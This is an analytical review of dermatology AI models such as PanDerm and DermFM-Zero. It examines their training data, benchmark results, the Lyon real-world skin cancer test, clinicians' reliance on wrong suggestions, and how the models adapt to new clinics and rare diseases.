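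*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2025) audits two widely used benchmarks for duplicates, wrong labels and leakage between training and test images. *LENS-GRF* (2026) reports identical files in both the training and test sets of ACNE04, a collection of acne photographs. The comparison used digital fingerprints that match only when two files are identical byte for byte, and the paper notes that this method would miss a cropped copy or a second photograph of the same patient.

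*DermoGPT* (2026), which presents a dermatology model that answers in text, went further by keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split and removing near-duplicates with perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking pictures similar codes. This still left 646,018 image-text pairs for training.

These checks compare images, but a model trained on captions can also learn about a disease from text. Showing that a condition is absent from such a model's pretraining data also requires searching the captions for every spelling and synonym of its name. If a model was pretrained on unlabelled images, there are no captions to search, so a dermatologist would have to look through the images.

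## The PanDerm model on 1,117 realistic cases

Most of PanDerm's training images are private, so the SkinMap audit cannot show which diseases they include. Test results are the next best evidence. Yan and colleagues published a large set of results when they introduced the model in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. A year later, a team in Lyon published a harder test that deliberately included rare tumours.

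### PanDerm's training

The 2,149,706 training images came from 11 institutions and are of four types.

| Image type | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Crops of single spots from whole-body photographs | 35% | An Australian study of moles; ISIC's 2024 contest |
| Microscope images of skin tissue | 25% | The Cancer Genome Atlas; German pathology institutes |
| Clinical photographs | 21% | Over 150 clinics in Australia and New Zealand; two teaching collections |
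| Dermoscopic images | 18% | The same clinics; mole studies in Brisbane |

The mix leans heavily towards moles and skin cancer. In one of the Australian studies, 304 of the 314 participants had previously had a melanoma. Yan and colleagues mention rare conditions and genetic disorders only when describing the two teaching collections, which supply 149,377 photographs, or 7% of the total.

PanDerm learned from these images by a variant of ADAPT's masking method in which the teacher is CLIP, a general model whose weights stay fixed. The student receives an image with half its squares hidden and computes features for the visible half. A small add-on network predicts the features of the hidden half. CLIP receives the whole image, and training adjusts the student and the add-on until their features match CLIP's for both halves.

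Yan and colleagues also tried teachers trained on medical images, but these did worse, probably because they had learned from too few skin images. With CLIP as the teacher, PanDerm averaged 94.6 out of 100 on eight benchmarks, against 92.2 for CLIP alone. Only a test can show whether PanDerm's features separate an unfamiliar disease from similar-looking ones.

### What the "rare condition" results measured

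Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm on 28 benchmarks, including outlining lesions, counting moles and predicting whether a melanoma will spread. It significantly outperformed three other pretrained networks on nine of ten datasets for diagnosing moles and skin cancers.

Yan and colleagues also say the model can diagnose both common and rare conditions. One of the broadest tests, MMT-74, has 38,476 clinical photographs of 74 conditions. Their supplementary tables report a weighted F1 of 0.488 and a balanced accuracy of 0.174, compared with 0.014 for guessing. The gap between the F1 and the balanced accuracy suggests the model does poorly on the less common conditions. A model that correctly identified ten conditions 70% of the time and the other 64 only 9% of the time would have about the same balanced accuracy.

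In the supplementary tables, PanDerm's lead over the other networks in weighted F1 was 0.03 with 9 conditions, 0.08 with 23 and 0.07 with 74. These figures only partly support Yan and colleagues' statement that its advantage grew as the number of conditions increased.

Few of the 74 conditions are rare. The list includes eczema, warts, skin tags and 22 kinds of mole or other pigmented spot. It includes neither Merkel cell carcinoma nor acral melanoma, which grows on the palms or soles or under the nails, although it has four kinds of harmless mole from these places.

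PanDerm also had labelled examples of every condition in these tests. It was tested on MMT-74 with a linear probe, so all 74 condition names were already in its label set. The MMT-74 photographs come from the same clinic collection that supplied two-thirds of PanDerm's clinical photographs for pretraining, so the conditions were almost certainly in the pretraining data too. The scores measure how well the model learns an uncommon condition from labelled examples, not how it handles a condition missing from its label set.

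Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests covered about 200 conditions out of more than 1,000, with few rare genetic disorders or complex systemic diseases. The teaching collections included genetic disorders, so PanDerm probably trained on some diseases that nobody has tested it on.

Their three studies with clinicians had the same limit:

- **Early melanoma.** PanDerm was 10.2 points more accurate than the average of 12 clinicians on series of dermoscopic images taken over time. It identified 69 of 89 melanomas from the first image, and the clinicians identified 29.
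- **Seven kinds of lesion.** With PanDerm's suggestions, the accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80%.
- **128 skin conditions.** With its suggestions, 37 readers included the right diagnosis in their top three 63.4% of the time, up from 54%. General practitioners and other non-specialists gained 16.5 points.

In the third study, the readers typed their diagnoses from memory, while the model had learned the task from examples and could choose from a fixed list. A fixed list is a considerable advantage when it always contains the right answer.

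### The Lyon test

In June 2026, Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues published *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* in *JAMA Dermatology*. Thomas explains the motive in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. His students kept asking whether they still needed to learn dermoscopy, and he thought earlier contests between doctors and software had been unfair to the doctors because they were so unlike a consultation.

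The cases came from the Test of Dermoscopy for International Validation (TODIV), which the Lyon group built for doctors to assess their own skills. *Taking an Online Dermoscopy Test Improves the Practice* (Anriot, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes general practitioners who took the test, most of whom had used dermoscopy for less than a year.

According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, each of the 1,117 cases included patient details, the lesion's history, at least one ordinary photograph and one dermoscopic image. The team kept the uneven image quality of everyday practice and deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test a total of 1,092 times, sorting lesions into nine categories.

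Three AI systems were evaluated on the same test: an older convolutional network, a version of PanDerm that used only the dermoscopic image, and a multimodal version that also used the photographs and patient data. Thomas says each system ran 100,000 tests. ConsultantLive's *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* gives the standard deviations below.

| Reader | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
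|---|---|---|
| Physicians with over ten years' experience | 74.2% | 5.7 |
| PanDerm, dermoscopy only | 72.2% | 3.5 |
| PanDerm, multimodal | 66.3% | 3.8 |
| All physicians | 65.9% | 10.5 |
| Older network | 56.7% | 3.9 |

The AI systems' scores vary by about as much as chance would produce if each test were a random draw of roughly 150 cases. The physicians' scores vary far more because their skills differ. The experts' lead over PanDerm is small compared with the variation. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert would outscore the dermoscopy-only version about six times in ten.

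PanDerm led the average doctor by about 6 points here, compared with 12 points in its developers' own study of seven kinds of lesion, where it scored 81% and unaided clinicians scored 69%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different clinicians and categories.

The test was only partly independent. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) lists eleven authors, four of whom (Yan, Tschandl, Ge and Kittler) also worked on PanDerm. Their involvement makes it less likely that the Lyon team set the model up badly, and they had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it is.

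The average for all physicians depends heavily on who took the test. The readers were mostly French, with a median age of 33, so comparisons by experience are more informative. The ASCO Post gives 59.1% for physicians with less than a year of dermoscopy experience. ConsultantLive and HealthDay (2026) give 68.2% for everyone with under three years. That cannot be right, because more experienced physicians scored higher and the average for all physicians was only 65.9%. The 68.2% figure probably belongs to physicians with one to three years' experience. The Lyon team concluded that PanDerm surpassed readers with under three years' experience, matched those with three to ten, and remained behind those with more than ten.

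### Why it separated cancers from harmless lesions better than it named them

The dermoscopy-only version did best on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The ASCO Post reports an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. If that consensus was a simple majority vote, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The comparison then favours the model, whose AUROC also reflects how well it ranks lesions by degree of suspicion.

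A model can correctly judge whether a lesion is malignant even when it names the wrong disease. Suppose a model shown a squamous cell carcinoma assigns 40% to basal cell carcinoma, 35% to squamous cell carcinoma, 5% to melanoma and 20% to harmless lesions (invented numbers). Its top answer is wrong in the nine-category test, but the three cancers add up to 80%, so it correctly calls the lesion malignant. Likewise, a model that mistakes one harmless growth for another can still correctly call it harmless.

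The physicians and the model also struck different balances between missed cancers and false alarms. PanDerm cleared 94% of benign lesions and the physicians 65%. The balanced accuracies were 0.82 and 0.65, from which the sensitivities follow:

PanDerm: 2 × 0.82 − 0.94 = 0.70

Physicians: 2 × 0.65 − 0.65 = 0.65

Out of 100 cancers and 100 benign lesions, PanDerm would therefore miss about 30 cancers and raise 6 false alarms, while the average physician would miss about 35 cancers and raise 35 false alarms. These figures don't fit the Dermatology Times report that physicians as a whole had higher sensitivity than PanDerm, but they are consistent with The ASCO Post's narrower statement that the expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

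Missing three cancers in ten is a serious fault in a tool meant to reassure patients. Some of these misses result from the cut-off, which a developer could lower to catch more cancers, though this would also cause more false alarms. A lower cut-off would do little to catch a cancer that the model scores as clearly harmless, which is the most likely error for a tumour that was rare in its training data.

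Naming lesions is harder because the model has to tell similar ones apart, and that depends on having enough labelled examples of each. With only the dermoscopic image, the better version of PanDerm came within two points of the experts, who could also use the patient's history and ordinary photographs.

### Why photographs and patient data did not help

The multimodal version had the same information as the physicians but was 5.9 points less accurate than the dermoscopy-only version. The Lyon team, quoted by McNulty (2026) in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, suggests that the photographs were unsuitable for the model. PanDerm was trained on close-ups, whereas the test photographs were taken from further away and showed more complex scenes. A doctor can find the lesion in a distant photograph and note where it sits on the body, but a network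 trained on the texture and borders visible in close-ups receives only a few blurred pixels of lesion and still combines the resulting features with the dermoscopic ones as if they were reliable.

This explanation fits PanDerm's pretraining, in which two-thirds of the clinical photographs came from a collection that mostly pairs them with dermoscopic images of the same lesion. It also fits an experiment on whole-body photographs in the original paper, where extra data did help. PanDerm found 20 of 28 malignant lesions from the images alone and 25 when it also had measurements of each lesion's size, shape and colour. One camera system produced all the images and measurements used for training and testing in that experiment.

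The explanation is still unproven. The multimodal version added photographs and patient data together, so its result cannot show which of them worsened performance. A version with dermoscopy and patient data but no photographs would have helped to separate their effects.

The extra data also seem to have made the model more likely to classify lesions as benign. McNulty reports that the multimodal version correctly classified 97% of benign lesions. No system had a balanced accuracy above 0.82, so this version can have detected at most about two-thirds of the cancers.

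Many of the cancers that both versions missed were on the hands and feet (acral sites). The Lyon team suspects that public training datasets have too few acral melanomas, which agrees with SkinMap's finding that melanoma under the nail is scarce or missing in public images. PanDerm's earlier benchmarks were unlikely to reveal this weakness. The 1,232 HAM10000 images that Yan and colleagues analyzed by body site included only 18 from hands and 30 from feet, and the model's sensitivity was at least 97% on both.

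### Whether "uncommon" means "unseen"

Thomas says the cases in the Lyon study included very rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma, and Practical Dermatology reports that the team lists rare and atypical lesions among AI's current limitations. This doesn't establish that the study tested diseases missing from PanDerm's training, because a lesion can be difficult for a classifier without being new to it.

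"Atypical" usually describes an unusual example of a familiar disease, such as a melanoma with no pigment. The classifier's categories include the correct diagnosis, but it fails to recognise the disease. Acral melanoma is similar, since "melanoma" is a standard category even if most of the training examples come from the back and legs.

Merkel cell carcinoma is more likely to be missing from PanDerm's training data, but its status is unclear in both the pretraining data and the test. The pretraining images have no labels, and the more than 150 clinics that collected them over 15 years could well have photographed some cases. The test has only nine categories and almost certainly groups rare tumours under broader headings, so a model could be marked correct on a Merkel cell carcinoma without having a category for it. The 2019 ISIC contest, which withheld some diseases from the training data,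 is more informative about missing diseases.

Press accounts of the Lyon study report accuracy by the physicians' experience, but not for each of the nine categories or for rare tumours. Their most specific evidence is the remark about acral sites, and the Lyon team itself calls that pattern only apparent.

*SkinGPT-X* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, made up of several cooperating AI agents, outperformed PanDerm on 564 cases of eight rare conditions. The largest groups were Merkel cell carcinoma (115 cases), generalised pustular psoriasis (110) and Behçet's disease (81). But the test used a fine-tuned version of PanDerm, which had presumably learned these conditions from labelled examples, so the result leaves open how PanDerm handles unfamiliar ones.

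The overall accuracy in Lyon also doesn't show how well PanDerm handles diseases with no labelled training examples. PanDerm trailed the experts by two points, or about 22 of the 1,117 cases, and a few dozen tumours of unfamiliar kinds could account for the whole gap. If 56 of the cases, or 5%, were diseases with no labelled training examples and PanDerm got all of them wrong, it would need only 76% accuracy on the rest to reach its published 72.2%. To detect such a failure, researchers would have to match each diagnosis in the test against the classifier's training labels, then report accuracy separately for diseases with no examples, a few examples and many.

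## DermFM-Zero and naming rare diseases without task training

PanDerm needs labelled examples of a disease to learn to identify it, and most rare diseases have few. DermFM-Zero, which the same research group published in February 2026, needs only the disease's name. Yan and colleagues present this as a way to identify the many rare diseases, since training a new classifier for each is impractical.

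In the DermFM-Zero paper, "zero-shot" means that the model was not trained specifically for the test. The diseases in the test may still have appeared many times in its pretraining data, as they did for the paper's best-known result on rare diseases.

### Learning to match pictures and captions

The first stage of training repeats PanDerm's masking method on a larger collection that includes the Derm1M images and another 296,467 from atlases, textbooks and clinical guidelines. Yan and colleagues report a total of over 3 million unlabelled images, although the sources they list add up to about 2.85 million.

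The second stage used 1,014,085 images paired with text. More than half came from 141 skin clinics in Australia and New Zealand, whose records cover 65 kinds of skin disease. The rest came from Derm1M and teaching materials. The team trained a baseline model and used it to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. This removes irrelevant captions but could also remove correct captions of diseases the baseline model didn't recognise.

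One network turns each image into a list of numbers, u. Another, PubMedBERT, a language model that had already trained on medical papers, turns the text into a list v. Both lists have length one, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives their cosine similarity, u·v. For a batch of N pairs, training reduces this loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ) ]

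The first fraction measures how similar image i is to its own caption, relative to all the captions in the batch. The second measures how similar caption i is to its own image, relative to all the images. The small number τ magnifies the differences between similarities.

In a batch of two pairs with τ = 0.01, if an image has a similarity of 0.10 with its own caption and 0.08 with the other, its share is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁸) = 0.88, which adds −log 0.88 = 0.13 to the sum. If training raises the first similarity to 0.12, the share becomes 0.98 and the penalty falls to 0.02. DermFM-Zero's batches had 4,096 pairs, so each caption was compared with 4,095 others.

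The loss doesn't use a fixed list of diseases, but it can only link words and appearances that occur in the training pairs. Some conditions occur far more often than others. Actinic keratosis appears 110,902 times, and the twelve most frequent conditions together appear about 496,000 times. Yan and colleagues describe the training data for Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis as scarce but give no count.

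### Choosing among three names

To classify an image, the user supplies a list of disease names. The program inserts each name into seven sentences, such as "This is a skin image of psoriasis", converts each sentence to numbers with the text network, and averages the seven results. It then picks the name whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Two of the seven sentences call the disease a skin cancer, even when it is acne. Every name gets the same two sentences, which probably limits the effect on accuracy.

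Suppose a doctor types three disease names and submits two photographs, one of psoriasis and one of mycosis fungoides, a rare skin lymphoma whose early patches can resemble eczema. Mycosis fungoides is not among the three names. The similarities below are invented, and the shares come from the earlier softmax formula, again with τ = 0.01.

| Candidate name | Psoriasis photograph: similarity | Share | Lymphoma photograph: similarity | Share |
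|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 0.12 | 67% | 0.07 | 27% |
| Eczema | 0.11 | 24% | 0.08 | 72% |
| Ringworm | 0.10 | 9% | 0.04 | 1% |

The model names the psoriasis correctly with a share of 67%, then calls the lymphoma eczema with a share of 72%. All three names fit the lymphoma badly, but the shares don't show this, as with the pink scar in the earlier example. The raw similarities show the poor fit, but a cut-off for rejecting poor matches would be hard to choose, because even the best matches in the paper's examples of searching for images by caption have similarities of only about 10% to 12%.

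If the doctor adds "mycosis fungoides" and it has a similarity of 0.11 with the lymphoma photograph, its share is 94% and the model gives the right answer. This result is plausible because DermFM-Zero's training data includes the disease. But the doctor has to think of the lymphoma first. The doctor could instead give the model a long list every time, but a longer list contains more names that could score higher than the right one.

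### What the rare-disease score measured

Yan and colleagues tested DermFM-Zero on lists of very different lengths. The table gives balanced accuracy on three sets of clinical photographs for DermFM-Zero, the general model CLIP and two earlier dermatology models.

| Test | Names on the list | Guessing | CLIP | MONET | DermLIP | DermFM-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFFODIL-5 ("rare diseases") | 5 | 0.200 | 0.613 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.893 |
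| SD-128 | 128 | 0.008 | 0.121 | 0.211 | 0.275 | 0.498 |
| SNU-134 | 134 | 0.007 | 0.095 | 0.150 | 0.243 | 0.452 |

The score of 0.893 is weaker evidence of skill on rare disease than it appears, because only one of the five conditions is rare by any ordinary standard. That condition is SJS/TEN, the blistering reaction described in the first section. The other four are vitiligo, acne, hyperpigmentation and nail psoriasis, and acne is one of the most common diseases in dermatology.

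The paper's list of training conditions includes all five diseases, although SJS/TEN appears only as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, with no separate entry for its severe form, toxic epidermal necrolysis. The test therefore measures how well the model recognizes diseases from its pretraining.

The 0.893 is also an average over five classes, and the paper gives no separate figure for SJS/TEN. The model could reach that average by naming 95% of cases correctly in each of the other four classes and only 67% in SJS/TEN. Missing a third of SJS/TEN cases would be serious because the condition can kill within days.

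A short list also makes the task much easier. Suppose a model ranks the correct name first for half the images in a 128-name test and fifth for the other half, so its accuracy is 50%. If the list is cut to the correct name and four others drawn at random, the first half stay correct. For each image in the second half, there is about an 88% chance that all four names ranked above the correct one are removed. The same model's accuracy therefore rises to about 94%.

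The five conditions are also easy to tell apart. Vitiligo causes white patches and hyperpigmentation dark ones, and a program could find most cases of nail psoriasis by detecting a fingernail. CLIP, which has no special training in dermatology, scored 0.613. In the Derm1M paper, Yan and colleagues report that SigLIP, another general model, classified 70% of images correctly on the same five classes, close to MONET's 72%.

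DermFM-Zero's scores of 0.498 and 0.452 on the longer lists are impressive with so many names to choose from, but they are not evidence of skill on unseen disease either. One of the paper's charts names 15 common categories from SD-128, and all 15 appear in the training list, some under a slightly different name. One entry, "actinic solar damage(pigmentation)", matches exactly, including the missing space before the parenthesis. Derm1M's standard list merges disease names from several existing datasets, which probably explains the match.

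### How MONET and DermLIP compare

MONET's developers trained it on pairs of images and text from medical papers and textbooks, mainly to identify visual features such as colour and texture. DermLIP was trained on Derm1M, which has about four times as many images. When the Derm1M paper tested both on 113 conditions from Fitzpatrick17k, MONET was right 14% of the time and the best version of DermLIP 32%. That version combined an image network from PanDerm with a text network that accepts longer captions. A version with a standard image network and a shorter text limit reached 23%.

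More training pairs seem to help, but they are not the whole explanation. The DermFM-Zero paper describes DermLIP as generally the second-best model, but its table shows that MAKE, an earlier model from the same group that was also trained on Derm1M, often did better than DermLIP. MAKE scored 0.787 on DAFFODIL-5 and 0.322 on SNU-134. DermFM-Zero leads MAKE by 11 points on DAFFODIL-5, compared with the 16-point lead given in the paper's text.

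DermFM-Zero also doesn't lead on every measure. On the melanoma test from the first section, it had the best AUROC of the three models but caught 55% of melanomas, fewer than DermLIP. MONET caught 5%. Developers would have to set the cut-off for such a task by hand, which requires labelled cases.

### Diseases outside the training list

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their pretraining data cover only about 400 of the more than 2,000 skin conditions that exist, and the paper has no test devoted to the rest.

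The SkinMap audit, for example, listed nine nail conditions that are absent or scarce in public images. DermFM-Zero's training list includes three of them: myxoid cysts, koilonychia and Beau's lines. It has no entry for glomus tumours, trachyonychia, onychogryphosis, yellow nail syndrome or habit-tic deformity, and melanoma under the nail could appear only in the general melanoma entry. Some captions may still mention the missing conditions, since the list covers standard labels, not all the text.

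A user can still type "glomus tumour" even if no training pair showed one. PubMedBERT was probably trained on medical papers containing the term, so it would place the name near related words, such as those for other painful growths. But training on image-text pairs would not have moved the name towards images of the tumour. The name might be close to those images by chance, or it might be close to images of another disease, which the model could then mislabel as glomus tumour.

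Describing the disease in the prompt might work better than naming it, because the model has learned words for colour, shape and texture from thousands of other conditions. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* tested such prompts on models that generate text answers. One prompt adds a short description to each option, such as milky white patches with sharp borders for vitiligo, but the right disease still has to be among the options.

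Yan and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which future models would group unlabelled images by appearance, add the new patterns to the medical vocabulary, and let software agents look them up in the literature. They have already built part of this, a method that splits the image features into thousands of patterns and automatically gives each one the closest term in a fixed vocabulary. A pattern found only in an unlisted disease would also get the closest existing term, so the original problem would return on a smaller scale.

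A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could collect images of diseases that appear in neither the training list nor the captions, mix them with images of listed diseases, put all the names in one list and compare accuracy on the two groups. The difficulty is finding enough photographs of diseases that are rare in every collection.

### Help for general practitioners

In the paper's first study with doctors, Yan and colleagues tested whether the model helps in primary care, where clinicians see many conditions and have little specialist training. Thirty general practitioners from Australia, China and Europe assessed cases drawn from a bank of 150 that covered 98 conditions. Each case was a single photograph. The doctors typed a diagnosis, alternatives and a plan for the patient, then saw DermFM-Zero's top three suggestions and could revise their answers.

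| Measure | Unaided | With DermFM-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the doctor's top three | 0.266 | 0.482 |
| Appropriate management | 0.504 | 0.592 |
| Potentially harmful management | 0.400 | 0.341 |

For every 100 cases, the doctors had the right diagnosis in their top three about 22 more times, but they made only about 6 fewer potentially harmful plans. A third of their plans were still potentially harmful.

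The evidence for the drop in harm is weak. The p-value is 0.048 on a one-sided test, which checks only for a decrease, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.10. The table of detailed results also lists 12 readers, not 30. Each doctor answered a second time right after the first, and no comparison group took a second look without the model, so some of the gain could come from thinking again.

The study used public datasets, so the model's list presumably included the right name for every case, which it would not in a real clinic. The averages also combine cases where the suggestions were right with cases where they were wrong. The same drop of 6 harmful plans per 100 would result if the model turned 10 harmful plans into safe ones and 4 safe plans into harmful ones.

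The two skin cancer studies raise a similar problem. On the 1,117 Lyon cases, DermFM-Zero scored 71.7% with typed names alone, almost the same as the fine-tuned PanDerm that used only dermoscopy. It beat the average dermatologist (69.4%) but not clinicians with more than three years' dermoscopy experience. In the other study, the model's suggestions raised the accuracy of 34 clinicians from 50% to 61% on 11 categories. The results for individual categories omit "other malignant", where rare skin cancers belong.

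### When the advice is wrong

If a disease isn't on a model's list, the model's advice is bound to be wrong, so safety depends on doctors rejecting it. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues in several countries tested how well doctors reject wrong advice. Tschandl and Kittler later worked on DermFM-Zero.

Their readers, 302 clinicians from 41 countries, diagnosed images of pigmented lesions in seven categories, first alone and then with a network's probability for each category. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The team then imitated a faulty system by moving the top probability to a random wrong disease in cases the network had classified correctly. The 155 readers who took part in this test gained a median of 9.5% in accuracy with the normal advice and lost a median of 6.3% with the faulty advice. The faulty advice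 lowered accuracy in every experience group, including readers with more than ten years of practice.

Readers switched to the network's top answer more often when the network gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. Softmax can produce such a gap even for a disease that fits none of the names on the list. Readers who disagreed with the network typically kept their diagnosis only if the network ranked it second or third, but a disease missing from the list gets no rank, even when a doctor correctly suspects it. Experts who disagreed with the network switched 30% of the time when they felt sure and 54% when they didn't, but few doctors feel sure about a disease they have rarely seen.

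Clinicians may be more likely to accept a wrong suggestion after a run of correct ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 had wrong ones. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A dermatology model that does well on acne and eczema for months would build the same kind of trust before a clinician first uses it on a disease absent from its training data.

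Other experiments found smaller effects. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, asked 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care doctors and other physicians to diagnose photographs of 46 diseases. When a deep learning system suggested a wrong diagnosis, dermatologists and primary care doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. When all their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care doctors 14%.

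The 2% may understate the risk. Unaided, the primary care doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first only 13% of the time on the study's eight main diseases, so they had few correct diagnoses to abandon. If the 2% refers to all cases with a wrong suggestion, they could have abandoned as many as one in seven of their correct diagnoses. The website also told them the right answer after every case, so they could learn how often the system was wrong. Doctors seldom get such quick feedback in clinics.

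Doctors can also agree with a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study outside dermatology, found that doctors' first diagnosis matched the system's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the system ran hidden in the background. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors and software often confuse the same similar-looking conditions, so only part of the agreement is over-reliance.

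The display also affects how doctors use a system's suggestions. Groh and colleagues offered three buttons: make the suggestion the top diagnosis, add it to the alternatives, or ignore it. When the "top diagnosis" button came last instead of first, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often. The system also had an "other" category for diseases outside its eight main ones, a warning that a doctor facing an unlisted disease would need. Doctors never saw this category because the website replaced "other" with the name of a disease picked at random from 36.

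## How much new data closes the gap for missing conditions

Doctors don't reliably reject a model's wrong suggestions, so a better way to handle a disease missing from the training data is to train the model on images of it. The number of images needed depends on how else the clinic using the model differs from the clinics that supplied the training data. That clinic usually has different cameras, different patients and a different mix of diseases. To find out which of these differences lowers accuracy, researchers have to vary one at a time and hold the others constant.

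### The same model in 22 new clinics

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on 2,500 cases that 22 clinics around San Francisco had sent to Stanford's dermatologists between 2015 and 2021. The model takes up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions about the patient, then ranks 419 conditions. Its 41,290 training cases had only 204 different main diagnoses, so about half of the 419 conditions were never the main diagnosis in training.

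The team measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first three answers included the diagnosis a panel of dermatologists ranked first. The model scored 82.6% on new cases from its original sources. At Stanford, it scored 73.6% on photos taken by clinicians and 70.7% on photos taken by patients.

Who took the photo therefore had little effect on the model's accuracy. The patient's age, sex and skin type had no significant effect either, though the records listed only 63 patients with the two darkest skin types, enough to detect only a large gap. Accuracy did vary with the disease. The model was more accurate on growths, inflammatory diseases and hair conditions than on other groups, while the Stanford dermatologists' accuracy did not depend on the group. Infections, such as ringworm, shingles and intertrigo (a rash in the skin folds), were more common in Stanford's clinics,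 while acne, eczema, psoriasis, contact dermatitis and moles were more common in the training cases.

To isolate this effect, the team drew 500 cases from each set of photographs so that the mix of conditions matched the training data. Accuracy rose to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs, closing the whole gap, and to 79.1% on patients' own. When the team instead resampled the original test cases to match Stanford's mix, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 78.9%. By that calculation, the mix explains about two-fifths of the nine-point drop. This resampling matched only 11 broad groups of conditions, so the diseases within each group could still differ, which may be why the effect was smaller.

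### Four ways to adapt the model

The easiest remedy is to adjust the network's scores without changing the network. Rikhye and colleagues divided each raw score by a number, called a temperature, before applying the softmax formula.

The team fitted temperatures for the 11 groups of conditions, which allows one group to move up relative to another. Suppose the raw scores are 3.0 for eczema, 2.8 for psoriasis, 2.6 for contact dermatitis and 2.4 for ringworm. If the temperature is 0.75 for infections and 1 for the other three conditions, ringworm's score becomes 2.4 / 0.75 = 3.2 and it moves from fourth place to first. A single temperature for every condition would not change the order of the answers, so it could not change top-3 accuracy.

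The other methods retrain some or all of the model. The team set aside a fifth of the Stanford cases, roughly 450, for adaptation and tested every method on the rest.

| Method | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Adjust the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on the original cases, resampled to Stanford's mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain with randomly chosen Stanford cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
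| Retrain with Stanford cases added, favouring scarce conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same cases, retraining only the last layer | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| Stanford dermatologists | 77.8% | 86.8% |

The choice of cases mattered more than their number. Adding random cases raised accuracy on clinicians' photographs by less than 2 points, but favouring conditions scarce in the training data raised it by 11. Those cases came from a pool about 1% as large as the original training set. Retraining only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, which suggests that the network's features already separated the scarcer conditions and only the mapping from features to diagnoses needed correcting.

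These gains apply to conditions the model could already name. The team dropped any diagnosis that did not fit the list of 419 and excluded cases of unsupported conditions, so the experiment did not test diseases outside that list. The gains are also averages over all cases, so they don't show how many examples a single rare disease needs. The team suggests adjusting the scores when a clinic knows only what mix of conditions to expect, but in this experiment it fitted the temperatures on Stanford cases with known diagnoses.

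### Skin tone against disease mix

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of darker skin and different diseases, which usually occur together when a model is moved to a poorer country. They compared four models with frozen weights. One was an ordinary network already fine-tuned on HAM10000 and the 2019 ISIC images, so it specialised in moles and skin cancers. The others were DermLIP, MONET and DINOv3, the last of which had no dermatology training.

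For skin tone, they tested how well a linear probe separated benign from malignant lesions in each of DDI's three skin-tone groups. For disease, they used SCIN, a set of 6,517 ordinary photographs, mostly of rashes and infections. "Category" means one of seven broad groups: inflammatory, infectious, vascular, neoplastic (growths), pigmentary, traumatic and other. The table gives balanced accuracy, except for the skin-tone gap, which is the difference between each model's best and worst group.

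| Model | Moles and cancers | SCIN categories | SCIN with ten examples per category | Skin-tone gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer network | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone. The skin cancer network's results support this conclusion, since its performance fell by 0.41 on unfamiliar conditions, compared with a skin-tone gap of 0.14. The other models' results offer much weaker support. DermLIP's performance fell by 0.16, barely more than its skin-tone gap, and DINOv3's also fell by 0.16, less than its skin-tone gap of 0.18.

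Each drop in performance also combines a change of disease with a change of image type, because the familiar images are dermoscopic and the SCIN images are not. The skin-tone gaps come from only 55 to 77 test images per group, and some gap between the best and worst of three groups would appear even if the model treated all three alike. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. These results therefore don't give a reliable size for the effect of either unfamiliar disease or skin tone, and they don't justify ignoring the shortage of dark-skin images that the SkinMap audit found.

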